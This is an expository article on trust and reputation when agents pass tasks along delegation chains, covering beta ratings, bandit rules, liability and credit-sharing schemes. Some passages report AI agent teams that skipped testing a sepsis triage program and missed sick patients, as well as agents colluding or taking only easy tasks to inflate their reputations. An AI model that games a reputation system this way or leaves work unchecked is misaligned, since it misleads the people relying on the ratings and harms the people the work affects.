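# Delegation chains in multi-agent systems: what an agent's record shows when it can pass tasks on

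## How passing a task on separates an agent's record from its ability

In multi-agent systems, delegation means that one agent asks another to carry out a task on its behalf. The agents may be programs, people or companies. The one that asks is the *delegator* and the one that accepts is the *delegatee*. A delegatee often does the work itself, but in many systems it can also pass the task to another agent, which can pass it on again. When that happens, the result depends partly on agents the delegator didn't choose, and the delegator has to decide how the result should change its opinion of its own delegatee.

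In *Sub-delegation and Trust*, Burnett and Oren (2012) give an example in which Alice asks Bob to book her a hotel. Bob knows little about hotels, so he asks Charlie. Charlie passes the request to Debbie, who books a bad hotel. Burnett and Oren's intuition is that Bob "has done nothing wrong", so Alice should lose the least trust in Bob, more in Charlie and the most in Debbie. This seems fair to Bob, but it is less clear that it helps Alice, because if Bob always goes to Charlie and Charlie always goes to Debbie, asking Bob again will get her another bad hotel.

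When Bob passes the task on, he is *sub-delegating*, which is also called *recursive delegation* when it can repeat. The sequence Alice, Bob, Charlie, Debbie is a *delegation chain*. Debbie, who does the work, is the *executor*, and Bob and Charlie are *intermediaries*. The *delegation graph* is the wider network, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it can pass tasks to, and a chain is one path through it. Bob may know five other people who book hotels, and although they aren't in the chain that produced the bad booking, they matter a good deal to what happens the next time Alice asks him.

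Arrangements like this are common. Oren (2023), in *Revisiting MAB based approaches to recursive delegation*, gives the example of oil exploration, where a company hires a second company to find a ship, which hires a third to pick the crew. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a study of reputation in agent markets, describes an AI agent that serves a human client while contracting another agent for a specialised task or delegating part of the workflow. Afanador, Oren and Baptista (2018), in *Delegating via Quitting Games*, found that nearly all earlier research on trust considered only a single handover. Oren (2023) still noted only a few exceptions, and he had co-authored the ones he cited.

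### What an ordinary rating counts

An agent's *record* is the set of past successes and failures credited to it. A *rating* is a number computed from the record and used to predict how the next task will go. One of the simplest comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, who designed it for online commerce. For an agent with s successes and f failures,

rating = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

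The formula follows from a small statistical model. Suppose the agent succeeds at each task with a fixed but unknown probability p, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before any evidence arrives. After s successes and f failures, p follows a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1, and the rating is the mean of that distribution. An agent with no record starts at 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail give the example of seven successes and one failure, which yields 8/10, or 0.8. A single success yields 2/3 rather than a perfect score, so a short record cannot produce an extreme rating. As the record grows, the rating approaches the plain success rate.

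*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapts this method to negotiating agents that run on large language models. The language model counts the public events that are evidence for or against trusting a counterpart, and ordinary code turns the counts into a trust score.

All of this assumes that p is a property of the agent being assessed. That is a reasonable approximation when a delegatee does its own work. But when it passes a task on, the chance of success depends on which successor it chooses, on that successor's choices in turn, and on the skill of whoever finally does the task. A *naive rating* treats the direct delegatee as if it had done everything itself.

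A delegator also needs more than a table of ratings, because those ratings depend on its own past choices. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a user who decides task by task whether to rely on an AI agent and observes the agent's performance only if she delegates. Suppose a delegator has a familiar delegatee rated 0.6 and a newcomer with the starting rating of 0.5 but a true success rate of 0.9. If the delegator always picks the higher rating, the newcomer never gets a task, so it never builds a record that would correct its rating.

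Statisticians call this problem the *multi-armed bandit*, after the slot machine. A player faces several machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between exploration, which means trying machines to learn about them, and exploitation, which means playing the best one found so far. The usual measure of failure is *regret*, the success lost by not choosing the best option every time. A crude rule, ε-greedy, picks the option with the best record most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. A subtler rule, UCB1, adds a bonus of √(2 ln n / m) to each option's average, where n is the total number of plays so far and m is the number of plays of that option. The bonus favors options that have been tried less. After 100 tasks, a delegatee that has had only 5 of them gets a bonus of about 1.36, while one that has had 50 gets about 0.43.

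### A small graph in which the rating picks the wrong agent

Oren uses a graph of six agents to show how delegation chains cause problems for this approach. Agent a wants a task done and can give it to b or c. Agent b can pass it to d or e, while c can pass it only to f. Oren ranks the three executors, d, e and f, but doesn't give their rates. The rates here are illustrative and keep his ranking.

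| Route | Executor's success rate |
|---|---|
| a → b → d | 0.2 |
| a → b → e | 0.9 |
| a → c → f | 0.6 |

In Oren's example, agent a does not know that b and c pass tasks on. It gives its first task to b, which passes it to d, and d fails. It gives its second task to c, which passes it to f, and f completes it. The beta rating is now 1/3 for b and 2/3 for c, so agent a trusts c more. Agent e, the best executor in the graph, has received no tasks. This kind of outcome is common. If b tries d first, d fails and f succeeds 48 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.6).

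A longer record makes the ratings accurate, but it does not lead a to the best route. Suppose b splits its tasks evenly between d and e. A task given to b then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. After 100 tasks each, a typical record for b is 55 successes and 45 failures, a rating of 0.549, and a typical record for c is 60 and 40, a rating of 0.598. Agent a therefore prefers c, which is the right choice given how b behaves. But the 0.9 route runs through b, so a never benefits from it and loses about 30 successes in every 100 tasks compared with the best route in the graph. This loss does not appear if a measures its regret only against the two agents it can see, because c is the better of the two.

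The figure of 0.55 also doesn't show whether b does its own work. If b picks between d and e at random for each task, its successes and failures will have the same statistical pattern as those of an agent that works alone and succeeds 55 per cent of the time. Counting more outcomes won't distinguish the two agents. Telling them apart takes other evidence, such as a record of who did each task. They should be treated differently, because the agent that works alone can improve only if its skill changes, whereas b could reach 0.9 tomorrow by sending everything to e. Agent b would overtake c as soon as e's share passed four tasks in seven.

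In practice b may well be learning too. If it keeps its own ratings for d and e, it will come to favour e, and its results will improve. But b learns only from the tasks that reach it. If a stops sending it tasks after a few early failures, b no longer collects the evidence that would have led it to e, so a's low rating of b helps to keep b's routing poor. In *Algorithms for Recursive Delegation*, Afanador, Baptista and Oren describe the general difficulty that a delegator must learn how good its neighbours are at delegating as well as at executing, while those neighbours are still learning the same things about theirs. The familiar guarantees for bandit rules hold when each option's chance of success stays fixed, but in a chain it changes, at least until every agent has finished learning.

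Exploration has a similar problem. Agent a learns nothing about e from fifty tasks that went through b to d, but UCB1 counts them as fifty trials of b and shrinks b's exploration bonus accordingly. Delegation-aware versions of these rules therefore score b by the routes available through it.

An agent's record can also overstate what it can now do. Suppose b had found e early and sent it everything. After 100 tasks b's record would be about 90 successes and 10 failures, for a rating of 0.892, and a would rightly prefer it to c. Then e leaves the system, and b has only d to turn to. Because b's record is unchanged, a keeps sending it tasks, which now succeed one time in five. At average rates, it takes about 75 more tasks before b's rating drops below c's, and d completes around 15 of them where f would have completed 45. A longer history would delay the correction further. If b had earned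 its 90 per cent over 1,000 tasks, the correction would take about 750. Jøsang and Ismail give older feedback less weight because an agent may change its behaviour over time, and this would shorten the delay. But b's own behaviour has arguably not changed, since it still passes each task to the best executor it can reach.

### Whom to choose next, and who answers for last time

After the bad hotel, Alice wants to know whether asking Bob again would go well, which is a question of *prediction*. She may also want to know who should apologise, pay or lose standing over the booking, which is a question of *blame*. The two are easy to confuse because, in ordinary life, the person who botched the last job is often the one to avoid for the next.

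In a delegation chain, an agent's responsibility for past results can quickly diverge from how well we should expect it to do next. Suppose Bob hears Alice's complaint, drops Charlie and finds a reliable agency. Alice now has good reason to expect a decent hotel from him, but he still owes her whatever he owed her for the ruined trip. Or suppose Bob had checked Charlie's references carefully, could not have known about Debbie, and has nobody else to ask. Alice might excuse him completely and still be wise to book elsewhere. Agent b is a starker case after e leaves, because it has succeeded in 90 of 100 tasks and has little to answer for, yet its prospects are dismal.

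*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for delegation among AI agents and people, defines reputation as a "predictive signal" that stands in for an agent's underlying reliability. It also holds an agent accountable for the whole of any task it accepts, even when a subcontractor is at fault. If A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C's work causes a loss, A holds B liable and B seeks recourse from C. This is a sensible way to assign liability, since A has no agreement with C. But B's liability is an incomplete basis for predicting its future work, because B may have replaced C soon after the failure. If A lowers B's rating just because B was liable, it assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the cause of the failure is still in place.

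*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) treats attributing responsibility as backward-looking, useful for praise and blame but not for selecting a strategy, because nobody can be responsible for an outcome before it has happened. The paper uses a separate notion, responsibility anticipation, to predict what an agent may become responsible for if it acts in a certain way. Even without delegation, an honest and balanced review can be an unreliable guide to future performance when the circumstances differ, as Miles and Griffiths (2015) note in *Accounting for Circumstances in Reputation Assessment*. In *Trust Dynamics*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2004) reject the assumption that success always raises trust and failure always lowers it. In their account, an agent must first interpret why things turned out as they did. Sub-delegation makes this much harder, since the reason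 may lie with an agent two or three handovers away.

Designers still have practical reasons to keep a single number. Jøsang and Ismail introduced reputation systems as a way to encourage honest behaviour and to help people decide whom to trust, and one rating can serve both purposes tolerably well when each agent does its own work. The habit persists in newer designs. In *RAILS*, a proposed protocol for settling transactions between AI agents, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) list six separate questions about each transaction, including performance (did the action satisfy the obligation?) and attribution (who or what caused a failure?). Yet each decision the protocol issues both assigns fault and updates the agent's reliability record, which is used in later transactions. Burnett and Oren do something similar when they weight each agent's trust update by its position in the chain. They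 intend the weights to reflect responsibility but judge them by how well the whole system performs.

Letting blame for a failure affect the forecast of an agent's next result need not be a mistake, because the two are connected through incentives. An intermediary that expects to lose business over a subcontractor's failure has a reason to pick subcontractors carefully, which improves the next result. But this works only if the penalty changes what the intermediary does. Suppose Alice gives a task to Bob, who passes it to Charlie, and Charlie fails. If Bob has no better contact than Charlie, marking Bob down doesn't help him find one. If Bob has already replaced Charlie, marking Bob down makes Alice's forecast worse. A delegator seems better off judging blame separately from the forecast, and letting blame affect the forecast only where it expects the cause of the failure to recur.

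### What the standard models assume

Most of the literature on recursive delegation uses a simplified task, and the graph of six agents uses the same simplifications. Agents pass the task on whole, it either succeeds or fails, and no agent appears twice in the same chain.

The assumption that a task either succeeds or fails is probably the easiest of these to relax. Jøsang and Ismail allow fractional feedback, so a half-satisfactory hotel adds 0.5 to Bob's successes and 0.5 to his failures, and the formula still works. Oren leaves degrees of success for future work.

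Assuming that tasks are undivided is a more serious restriction. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to break a job into parts, do some of them, delegate the rest and combine the results. Suppose Bob books Alice's flight himself, gets the hotel through Charlie, and ends up with a room for the wrong week. The flight and the room are each fine, and the fault lies in how Bob combined them or in what he told Charlie. A chain with one executor at the end can't represent this kind of failure.

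The ban on repeats keeps a task from circling forever between agents that each judge the other better suited to it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a task may bounce back and forth between marginally qualified delegatees. Oren's algorithms enforce the ban by keeping track of the chain during the calculation and excluding every agent already on it. This assumes that each agent can learn who has handled the task before.

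In the graph, b only forwards tasks, but a real agent might sometimes do the work and sometimes pass it on. The usual solution is to give every such agent an imaginary partner that stands for "does the work itself". Oren calls the partner a virtual agent and marks it with a prime, and Afanador and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Recursive Delegation*, call it a dummy agent. The partner has no delegatees, so a task that reaches it stops there, and the real agent carries it out. Agent b now chooses among b′, d and e, so deciding whether to work or delegate becomes part of choosing a delegatee. The first delegator also gets a partner, a′, which stands for keeping the task. In the model in *The Confidence Game*, for instance, the user can always do the task herself and is certain to succeed, but at a higher cost than the agent's fee.

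With dummies in place, all work happens at the ends of the graph, and every success or failure has exactly one executor. If b′ succeeds 40 per cent of the time and b divides its tasks equally among b′, d and e, b's overall success rate is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.5, and each term in the sum describes one executor's skill. But a delegator can use this breakdown only if it knows which of the three did each task, not just that b returned a result.

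## Holding the direct delegatee to the final result

The simplest response to delegation chains is to keep the naive rating. Alice asked Bob to book a hotel and Bob agreed, so he is rated on the booking, whoever made it. On this view, choosing subcontractors and checking their work are part of Bob's skill, and he deserves a low rating if he does either badly.

An agent that checks delegated work can be much more reliable than the agent it delegates to. Suppose agent b sends every task to d, which succeeds 20 per cent of the time. b inspects the results, catches half of the failures and gives those tasks to e, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Then b delivers a good result with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.56. A delegator that rated b by d's skill would expect 0.2, while one that counted b's results would end up near 0.56.

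The method also needs little information, since the delegator only has to see whether the task it handed over was completed. This helps when b is unwilling to reveal more. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent may not want to expose its supplier to its client, and that the agents in a chain may not use the same monitoring protocols.

### When the direct delegatee's record is enough

Suppose b sends a fixed share πⱼ of its tasks to executor j, and executor j succeeds at a fixed rate pⱼ. A task given to b reaches executor j with probability πⱼ and then succeeds with probability pⱼ. Adding up over all the executors,

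b's chance of success = Σ πⱼpⱼ.

If b picks an executor afresh for each task and the outcomes are independent, then by the law of large numbers both the fraction of successes in b's record and the beta rating approach this same sum. A delegator needs this number to predict how its next task with b will go, and can estimate it from b's record without knowing the shares, the rates or how many executors there are.

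The length of the chain makes no difference. For an executor several handovers away, πⱼ is the product of the shares along the route. Suppose b gives half its tasks to d and half to another intermediary, g, which gives four in five of those to e and the rest to f. The shares are 0.5 for d, 0.4 for e and 0.1 for f. If d, e and f have success rates of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6, b succeeds 52 per cent of the time.

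The terms can change as long as the sum stays fixed, so b can move work between two equally good executors without affecting the delegator. The tasks also have to stay similar. If b's record comes from easy bookings, it's a poor guide to a hard one, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents can inflate their reputations by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The order of b's choices can matter too. If b alternates strictly between d and e, its record still tends to 0.55, but the next task will succeed with probability 0.2 or 0.9, depending on whose turn it is. The 0.55 figure is therefore right for planning a hundred tasks but not much use for a single urgent one.

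Even under ideal conditions, the record takes many tasks to become informative. In the six-agent graph, b has a success rate of 0.55 and c has a rate of 0.6. The chance that b has more successes than c is about one in five after 100 tasks each, and about one in a hundred after 1,000 tasks each. Two agents that did all their own work at those rates would be just as hard to tell apart, so sub-delegation isn't the cause.

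### What happens when the shares or the rates move

Now suppose b has completed n tasks at success rate P when something changes and its rate becomes Q. After m more tasks, the expected fraction of successes in its record is (nP + mQ) / (n + m), which differs from the new rate by

(P − Q) × n / (n + m).

If the record holds 100 old tasks, the error halves after 100 new tasks and falls to a tenth after 900. This is true whether b changed its shares, e got worse or e left.

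If b is still learning, its record instead understates how well it will do. Suppose b splits its first 40 tasks evenly between d and e, works out that e is better, and sends everything to e from then on. At task 40 its typical record is 22 successes, or 0.55, a little below c's 0.6. A delegator that chooses by record at that point drops b just before b starts succeeding 90 per cent of the time. If the delegator keeps b, b's record at task 60 is about 40 successes, or 0.67, still 23 points below its current rate.

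The usual repair is to give recent results more weight. A well-known version comes from Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*. Their model, FIRE, combines a delegator's own experience with reports from witnesses, rules about agents' roles, and references that the rated agent supplies. For its own experience, the delegator gives each result a value vᵢ from −1 (worst) to +1 (best) and takes a weighted mean:

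T = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = e^(−Δtᵢ/λ).

Here Δtᵢ is the age of the rating and λ controls how quickly ratings lose weight as they age. Huynh and colleagues give the example of λ = −5/ln(0.5), or about 7.2 days, which makes a rating from five days ago count half as much as one from today.

With that setting, suppose b does one task a day and succeeds ten times in a row. Then e leaves, and the next five tasks fail. The plain mean of the fifteen ratings is (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. In the weighted version, the five failures have a total weight of 3.86 and the ten older successes only 2.90, so

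T = (2.90 − 3.86) / (2.90 + 3.86) = −0.14.

Converted to success rates, the plain mean still gives an estimate of 67 per cent for b, and the weighted mean gives 43 per cent.

*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) argues that discounting an agent's past results is wrong if its success rate is fixed, though it may help if the agent switches between different ways of behaving. The paper studies a beta rating that multiplies all the old counts by a factor r whenever a new result arrives. At r = 0.9, a value that Jøsang and Ismail had used in simulations, the rating can never become more certain than an ordinary beta rating is after eight observations. ElSalamouny and colleagues also found nothing in the literature to justify any particular choice of r.

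Even if b and c have steady success rates and each gets one task a day, FIRE's rule with the five-day setting puts b ahead of c on roughly four days in ten. A longer history doesn't make the ranking more reliable, because the rule gives old results almost no weight.

b's low rating also persists if the delegator stops using b, because the weights of all b's ratings then shrink at the same rate and their weighted mean doesn't change. After 30 days without a task, each weight is 1/64 of what it was and T is still −0.14, even if b found a replacement for e on the second day. However, FIRE attaches a separate reliability value to each rating, which falls as the total weight falls. A delegator that checks both numbers can at least see that the low rating is stale.

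Miles and Griffiths, in *Incorporating Mitigating Circumstances into Reputation Assessment*, call recency "a blunt instrument". Recency weighting may give a freak result more influence than older, more representative ones, and an old result may still be a good guide if the circumstances are similar. They prefer to consult detailed records of who did what, and have tested this against FIRE. In a delegation chain, recency weighting also lowers an agent's rating only after new failures. Even if the delegator hears that e has shut down, b's rating won't drop until d has spoiled a few tasks.

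### Who answers to the delegator

The other argument for holding b to the result is about accountability. It has a long history in the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of the American rules. Its section 3.15 defines a subagent as someone whom an agent appoints to do what the agent had agreed to do for its principal, "and for whose conduct the appointing agent is responsible to the principal". If Alice is the principal, Bob is her agent and Charlie is Bob's subagent, then Bob answers to Alice for what Charlie does.

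However, Bob needs actual or apparent authority to appoint Charlie. He has actual authority if Alice's words or conduct lead him to reasonably believe that she wants him to appoint Charlie, and apparent authority if they lead a third party to reasonably believe that he may. He therefore needs authority both to involve someone else and to choose Charlie.

Alice also has a direct claim on Charlie. Under the American Law Institute's rule, Charlie is Alice's agent as well as Bob's, so he owes her an agent's duties, such as loyalty. The scheme that Tomašev and colleagues propose for AI agents gives the first delegator no such direct claim. Bob's responsibility also has limits, since under § 2351 of the California Civil Code, an agent who lawfully appoints a subagent is not responsible to third persons for what the subagent does. These agency-law rules apply to legal persons, so for AI agents they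 are best read as an analogy, or as rules for the people and companies that run them.

Tomašev and colleagues add ways of enforcing the principle. When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B has to verify C's work before using it. A then verifies B's contribution and checks that B verified C's properly, relying on signed reports that B passes up the chain. A third party may also have to certify that B is competent to check C's work. Much of the incentive comes from reputation, which an error would lower retroactively even if it surfaced after the period for disputes had ended. For long chains they suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the human user for new authority.

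Full liability might be worth insisting on because an agent that bears only part of a loss may skip a worthwhile check. Suppose a failed task costs the delegator $100, and b uses an executor that fails 10 per cent of the time. For $3, b can run a check that catches half of the failures in time to fix them at no further cost. The check prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 0.5 × $100 = $5, so it is worth running. b will run it if it bears the whole loss, but not if it bears only half, because the check would then save it just $2.50. This is a serious problem for any scheme that splits responsibility along the chain, unless the scheme gives intermediaries another reason to check.

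If b repaid every loss in full, the delegator would hardly need to forecast b's results. Predicting how d and e will perform would fall to b, which is better placed to do it. But b may not have the money, and some failures do harm that money can't undo. Tomašev and colleagues also want delegators to look beyond reputation scores to a delegatee's current state, including the sub-delegation chains it is using now. Their framework is a proposal without experiments, so it offers no evidence that liability would make AI intermediaries more careful.

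### Whether intermediaries check what they pass on

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on checking. It compared single AI agents with teams running on the same model. In each team, a manager split the task into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message one another. The researchers ran five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically about 30 times in each arrangement.

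In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data supplied, so the agents had to decide how to trade safety against cost. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

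On three of the models, the teams did far worse than the single agents, trailing by 59 percentage points on Mythos Preview, 36 on Opus 4.7 and 35 on Opus 4.6. The gap was about 1 point on Sonnet 4.6 and about 5 on Opus 4.1.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Across all five models, the average gap shrank by 84 per cent, from 24 points to 4, once the analysis accounted for the three behaviours. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so the result doesn't prove that the lack of checking caused most of the gap.

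The link was much weaker in a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation. The teams trailed by 3 points on Mythos Preview and by 12 to 17 on the other models. The same three behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the average gap, and the effect was not statistically significant.

Requiring the manager to approve each coder's work before the coder could finish didn't reliably close the gap in either task, even when the instructions told reviewers to look for safety problems in the system as a whole. The most reliable fix was for the manager to write a safety document for the whole team and name one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file. In the sepsis task, teams set up this way scored 32 points higher than ordinary teams and also outscored single agents. Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager, who then decided what to do,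 was not a reliable fix for the sepsis program. The manager could read the shared files but not edit them, so making an agent responsible for the work may do little good if it can't repair that work.

Unlike b, these managers had no rating to protect and no losses to repay if the result was bad. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI intermediaries check by default, but it can't settle whether a stake in the result would change that. In the sepsis task, a naive rating of the manager would be deservedly low, but it wouldn't show the delegator that appointing a safety lead might work better than replacing the manager.

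### Careful intermediaries and bad luck

One objection is that this approach punishes an intermediary for someone else's failure, even if the intermediary took every reasonable care. Bob may have checked Charlie's references thoroughly, but Alice still marks Bob down when Charlie fails.

How much this lowers Bob's rating depends on his record. If he has 90 successes and 10 failures, one more failure moves his beta rating from 0.892 to 0.883. Over a long record, luck mostly evens out, and careful selection raises the success rate. A newcomer's rating drops much further, from 0.5 to 0.33, if it fails its first task, and it may not get a second. Recency weighting makes established agents somewhat more vulnerable to a single failure. In an example from ElSalamouny and colleagues, five successes followed by one failure give a beta rating of 0.75, but if each new result halves the weight of the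 earlier ones, the rating is about 0.5.

Excusing Bob whenever someone further down the chain was at fault would also discard evidence about how careful he is. Suppose careful intermediaries succeed 85 per cent of the time and careless ones 70 per cent, and Alice initially thinks Bob is equally likely to be either. A failure is twice as likely from a careless intermediary, so after one failure she should put the chance that he is careful at one in three. She should do this even if she knows that Charlie made the mistake, as long as she doesn't know how Bob came to choose him. Miles and Griffiths would disregard a failure caused by a subcontractor that the agent has since replaced, but they concede that using the bad subcontractor may still indicate poor judgement.

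As for fairness, someone can be liable without being at fault. The American Law Institute also sets out the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, which can apply even to an employer that wasn't careless. Similarly, Alice can ask Bob for her money back without thinking he was negligent.

The objection is stronger when the luck never evens out. Suppose one intermediary can reach e and another, equally careful, can reach only d. If they simply pass tasks on, the first will succeed 90 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, however long their records get. Their naive ratings should differ, but the second intermediary has no better agent to pass tasks to, like Bob when he has no better contact than Charlie. The easiest way for it to protect its record is to turn down difficult tasks, including some that no other available agent would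 do better.

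## Sharing credit and blame along the chain

When Debbie books a bad hotel, a naive rating lowers Alice's opinion of Bob and leaves her with no opinion of Debbie. Burnett and Oren proposed dividing credit or blame for the result among the agents in the chain. After each task, every agent updates its trust in all the agents after it, by an amount that depends on each later agent's position.

Alice would therefore update her trust in Bob, Charlie and Debbie. Bob would update his trust in Charlie and Debbie, and Charlie his trust in Debbie. One booking produces six updates, instead of the three that naive ratings would produce. Alice's update about Debbie is useful if Alice can ever give her a task directly.

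### Six ways to divide a result

Burnett and Oren use a trust model from subjective logic, a method of reasoning with uncertain opinions. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Managing Obligation Delegation*, adapt the same model and set out its formulas. An opinion has three parts that add up to 1. With r good experiences and s bad ones, they are

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

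The rating is the belief plus the uncertainty multiplied by the base rate, which is the trust an agent gets before there is any evidence and is usually 0.5. For an agent with 8 successes and 2 failures, belief is 0.667 and uncertainty is 0.167, so the rating is 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.167 = 0.75. With a base rate of 0.5, the formula always gives the same number as the beta rating.

To split the blame for a failure, the delegator adds a fraction to an agent's failure count, s, instead of 1. A full failure lowers the agent's score from 0.75 to 9/13, or about 0.69. A one-third share lowers it to 9/12.33, or about 0.73.

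Suppose Bob, Charlie and Debbie each start with 8 successes and 2 failures in Alice's records. The table gives the weight of the bad booking for each of them under Burnett and Oren's six schemes, followed by Alice's new rating of them. The paper gives no exact weights for the increasing and decreasing schemes, so the linear weights here are illustrative.

| Scheme | Bob | Charlie | Debbie |
|---|---|---|---|
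| Uniform | 1/3 → 0.730 | 1/3 → 0.730 | 1/3 → 0.730 |
| All to the first | 1 → 0.692 | 0 → 0.750 | 0 → 0.750 |
| All to the last | 0 → 0.750 | 0 → 0.750 | 1 → 0.692 |
| Increasing | 1/6 → 0.740 | 1/3 → 0.730 | 1/2 → 0.720 |
| Decreasing | 1/2 → 0.720 | 1/3 → 0.730 | 1/6 → 0.740 |
| Full weight to everyone | 1 → 0.692 | 1 → 0.692 | 1 → 0.692 |

If each delegator starts counting at its own delegatee, "all to the first" is the same as the naive rating. Full weighting gives Bob the same mark as the naive rating and also gives marks to Charlie and Debbie. Oren later assumed, in effect, full weighting for the standard ε-greedy rule, which updates the success rates of the executor and every delegating agent.

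### What a weight does to a long record

It is tempting to think that a small weight excuses Bob. It does so only for a while. Suppose he always has the same weight w and his tasks succeed at rate p. After n tasks his rating is typically

(wnp + 1) / (wn + 2),

which approaches p for any w above zero. The weight only changes how quickly it gets there. With a weight of one third, 30 tasks count as 10. If Bob keeps sending Alice's bookings to Debbie and they keep going wrong, his rating ends up where the naive rating would have put it.

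Burnett and Oren say their approach works with any trust model that allows weighted updates. *Explaining Reputation Assessments* (Nunes, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes both TRAVOS, which is based on the beta rating, and FIRE. TRAVOS would have to accept fractional counts, and the result would be the formula above. In FIRE's weighted mean, a constant position weight cancels out because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

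For the same reason, position weights do little to correct a stale record. In the six-agent graph, b needed about 75 more tasks to fall below c after losing e. If every result for b and c counts for only a third, b needs about 76, because the weighting shrinks the old successes and the new failures by the same factor.

Weights have a lasting effect when an agent's position varies. Suppose all chains have three agents after Alice. In half of Charlie's tasks, Alice asks him directly and he passes the task on, and half of these tasks succeed. In the other half of his tasks, he is the executor at the end of the chain and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. His rating tends to 0.7 if every result counts equally, 0.8 with the increasing linear weights and 0.6 with the decreasing ones.

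If Alice is deciding whether to ask Charlie again, the number she needs is 0.5, because he will be first in the chain. The decreasing scheme comes closer to 0.5 because it gives the most weight to tasks in which Charlie was first. The naive rating would converge to 0.5 in the long run, but it ignores what Alice could learn from his other tasks, which matters when she has asked him only once or twice.

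### What the simulation found

Burnett and Oren compared the schemes in a simulated system of agents that differed in how competent they were at each kind of task. An agent could do a task, delegate it or decline it, depending on its own ability and its trust in the agents it could communicate with. Agents learned only from their own experience and didn't exchange opinions. Burnett and Oren ran the simulation for about 500 steps and measured global utility, which is how well the system as a whole did.

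Decreasing and full weighting appeared to do best. This fits poorly with Burnett and Oren's own intuition that Debbie deserves most of the blame in the hotel case, which corresponds to the increasing scheme.

The conflict is easier to understand if the hotel intuition is about blame and the simulation is about prediction. Agents in the simulation used trust to choose whom to ask next, and an agent's direct delegatee is always first in the chain. Decreasing weights favour the evidence most relevant to that choice. Full weighting discards no evidence, so ratings move faster, and Burnett and Oren report that it made performance converge rapidly. This explanation of the conflict is plausible, but they don't test it.

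The evidence is also limited. The paper is a two-page extended abstract, and it doesn't report the number of agents, the length of the chains or the number of simulation runs. Chain length matters a lot because all six schemes are identical when the direct delegatee does the work itself. This one comparison isn't enough to justify choosing decreasing weighting over full weighting, or either over the naive rating, for a real system.

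Burnett and Oren call full weighting "inherently unfair" because it rewards or penalises intermediaries as if they had done the task alone. However, dividing the penalty could again stop b from running the $3 check that prevents an average loss of $5. Suppose b's loss of future business is proportional to its weight. If b is first in a chain of two, the decreasing scheme gives it two thirds of the penalty, so the check saves it $3.33 and is worth running. With one more agent in the chain, b's weight falls to a half, so the check saves it only $2.50 and b skips it. Under the increasing scheme, b wouldn't run the check in either case. Under full weighting, b would run it in both cases because it always has the whole $5 at stake.

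### Adding agents to collect more credit

Burnett and Oren also object that agents can exploit full weighting. Colluding agents can accept a task, pass it among themselves and then hand it to a highly trusted executor. If the executor succeeds, every colluding agent gets full credit without doing any work. A ban on repeats doesn't stop this, since the colluders are different agents.

They say that decreasing weights prevent this, because each sub-delegation reduces the weight of every agent in the chain. That is true of each agent taken separately. It isn't true of the group. With normalised linear weights, one colluder and an executor get 2/3 and 1/3 of the credit. Three colluders and an executor get 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the colluders' total rises to 0.9. In general, m colluders in front of one executor get

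1 − 2 / ((m + 1)(m + 2)).

The table gives the group's total credit for one success under each scheme.

| Scheme | One colluder | Three colluders |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight to everyone | 1 | 3 |
| All to the first | 1 | 1 |
| Decreasing | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Increasing | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| All to the last | 0 | 0 |

Decreasing weights cap the total at 1, which is an improvement on full weighting. They also mean that padding the chain lowers the rating of the agent at the front. If none of the agents has a record and the group does this ten times, with ten successes, a lone colluder would reach a rating of 0.88, but one with two accomplices behind it would reach only 0.83.

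But the accomplices reach 0.80 and 0.75. The last of them has the same rating as an agent with 8 successes and 2 failures of its own, although it has never done a task. The executor, which did all ten tasks, has a rating of 0.67 and ranks below all three. Padding therefore helps a group that wants several respectable reputations rather than one excellent one, which might suit an owner who runs many agents under different names.

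Only the two schemes that give all the credit or blame to one agent make the group's total independent of its size. Giving it all to the executor still lets the group do the easy tasks itself and put a disposable newcomer at the end of the chain to take the blame when a task looks likely to fail. Burnett and Oren's simulation had no colluders, and they left strategic behaviour for future work.

### Different rules for success and failure

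Credit and blame can be shared using different weights. Chen and colleagues separate them in a scheme for delegating *obligations*, actions that a user must complete by a deadline. In their example, a course leader must send a report to an external examiner at least three days before an exam board meets. The system can check whether she sends it but can't force her to. If she is too busy, she can offer the obligation to colleagues, who bid for it. The winner can then offer it to others, which Chen and colleagues call cascaded delegation.

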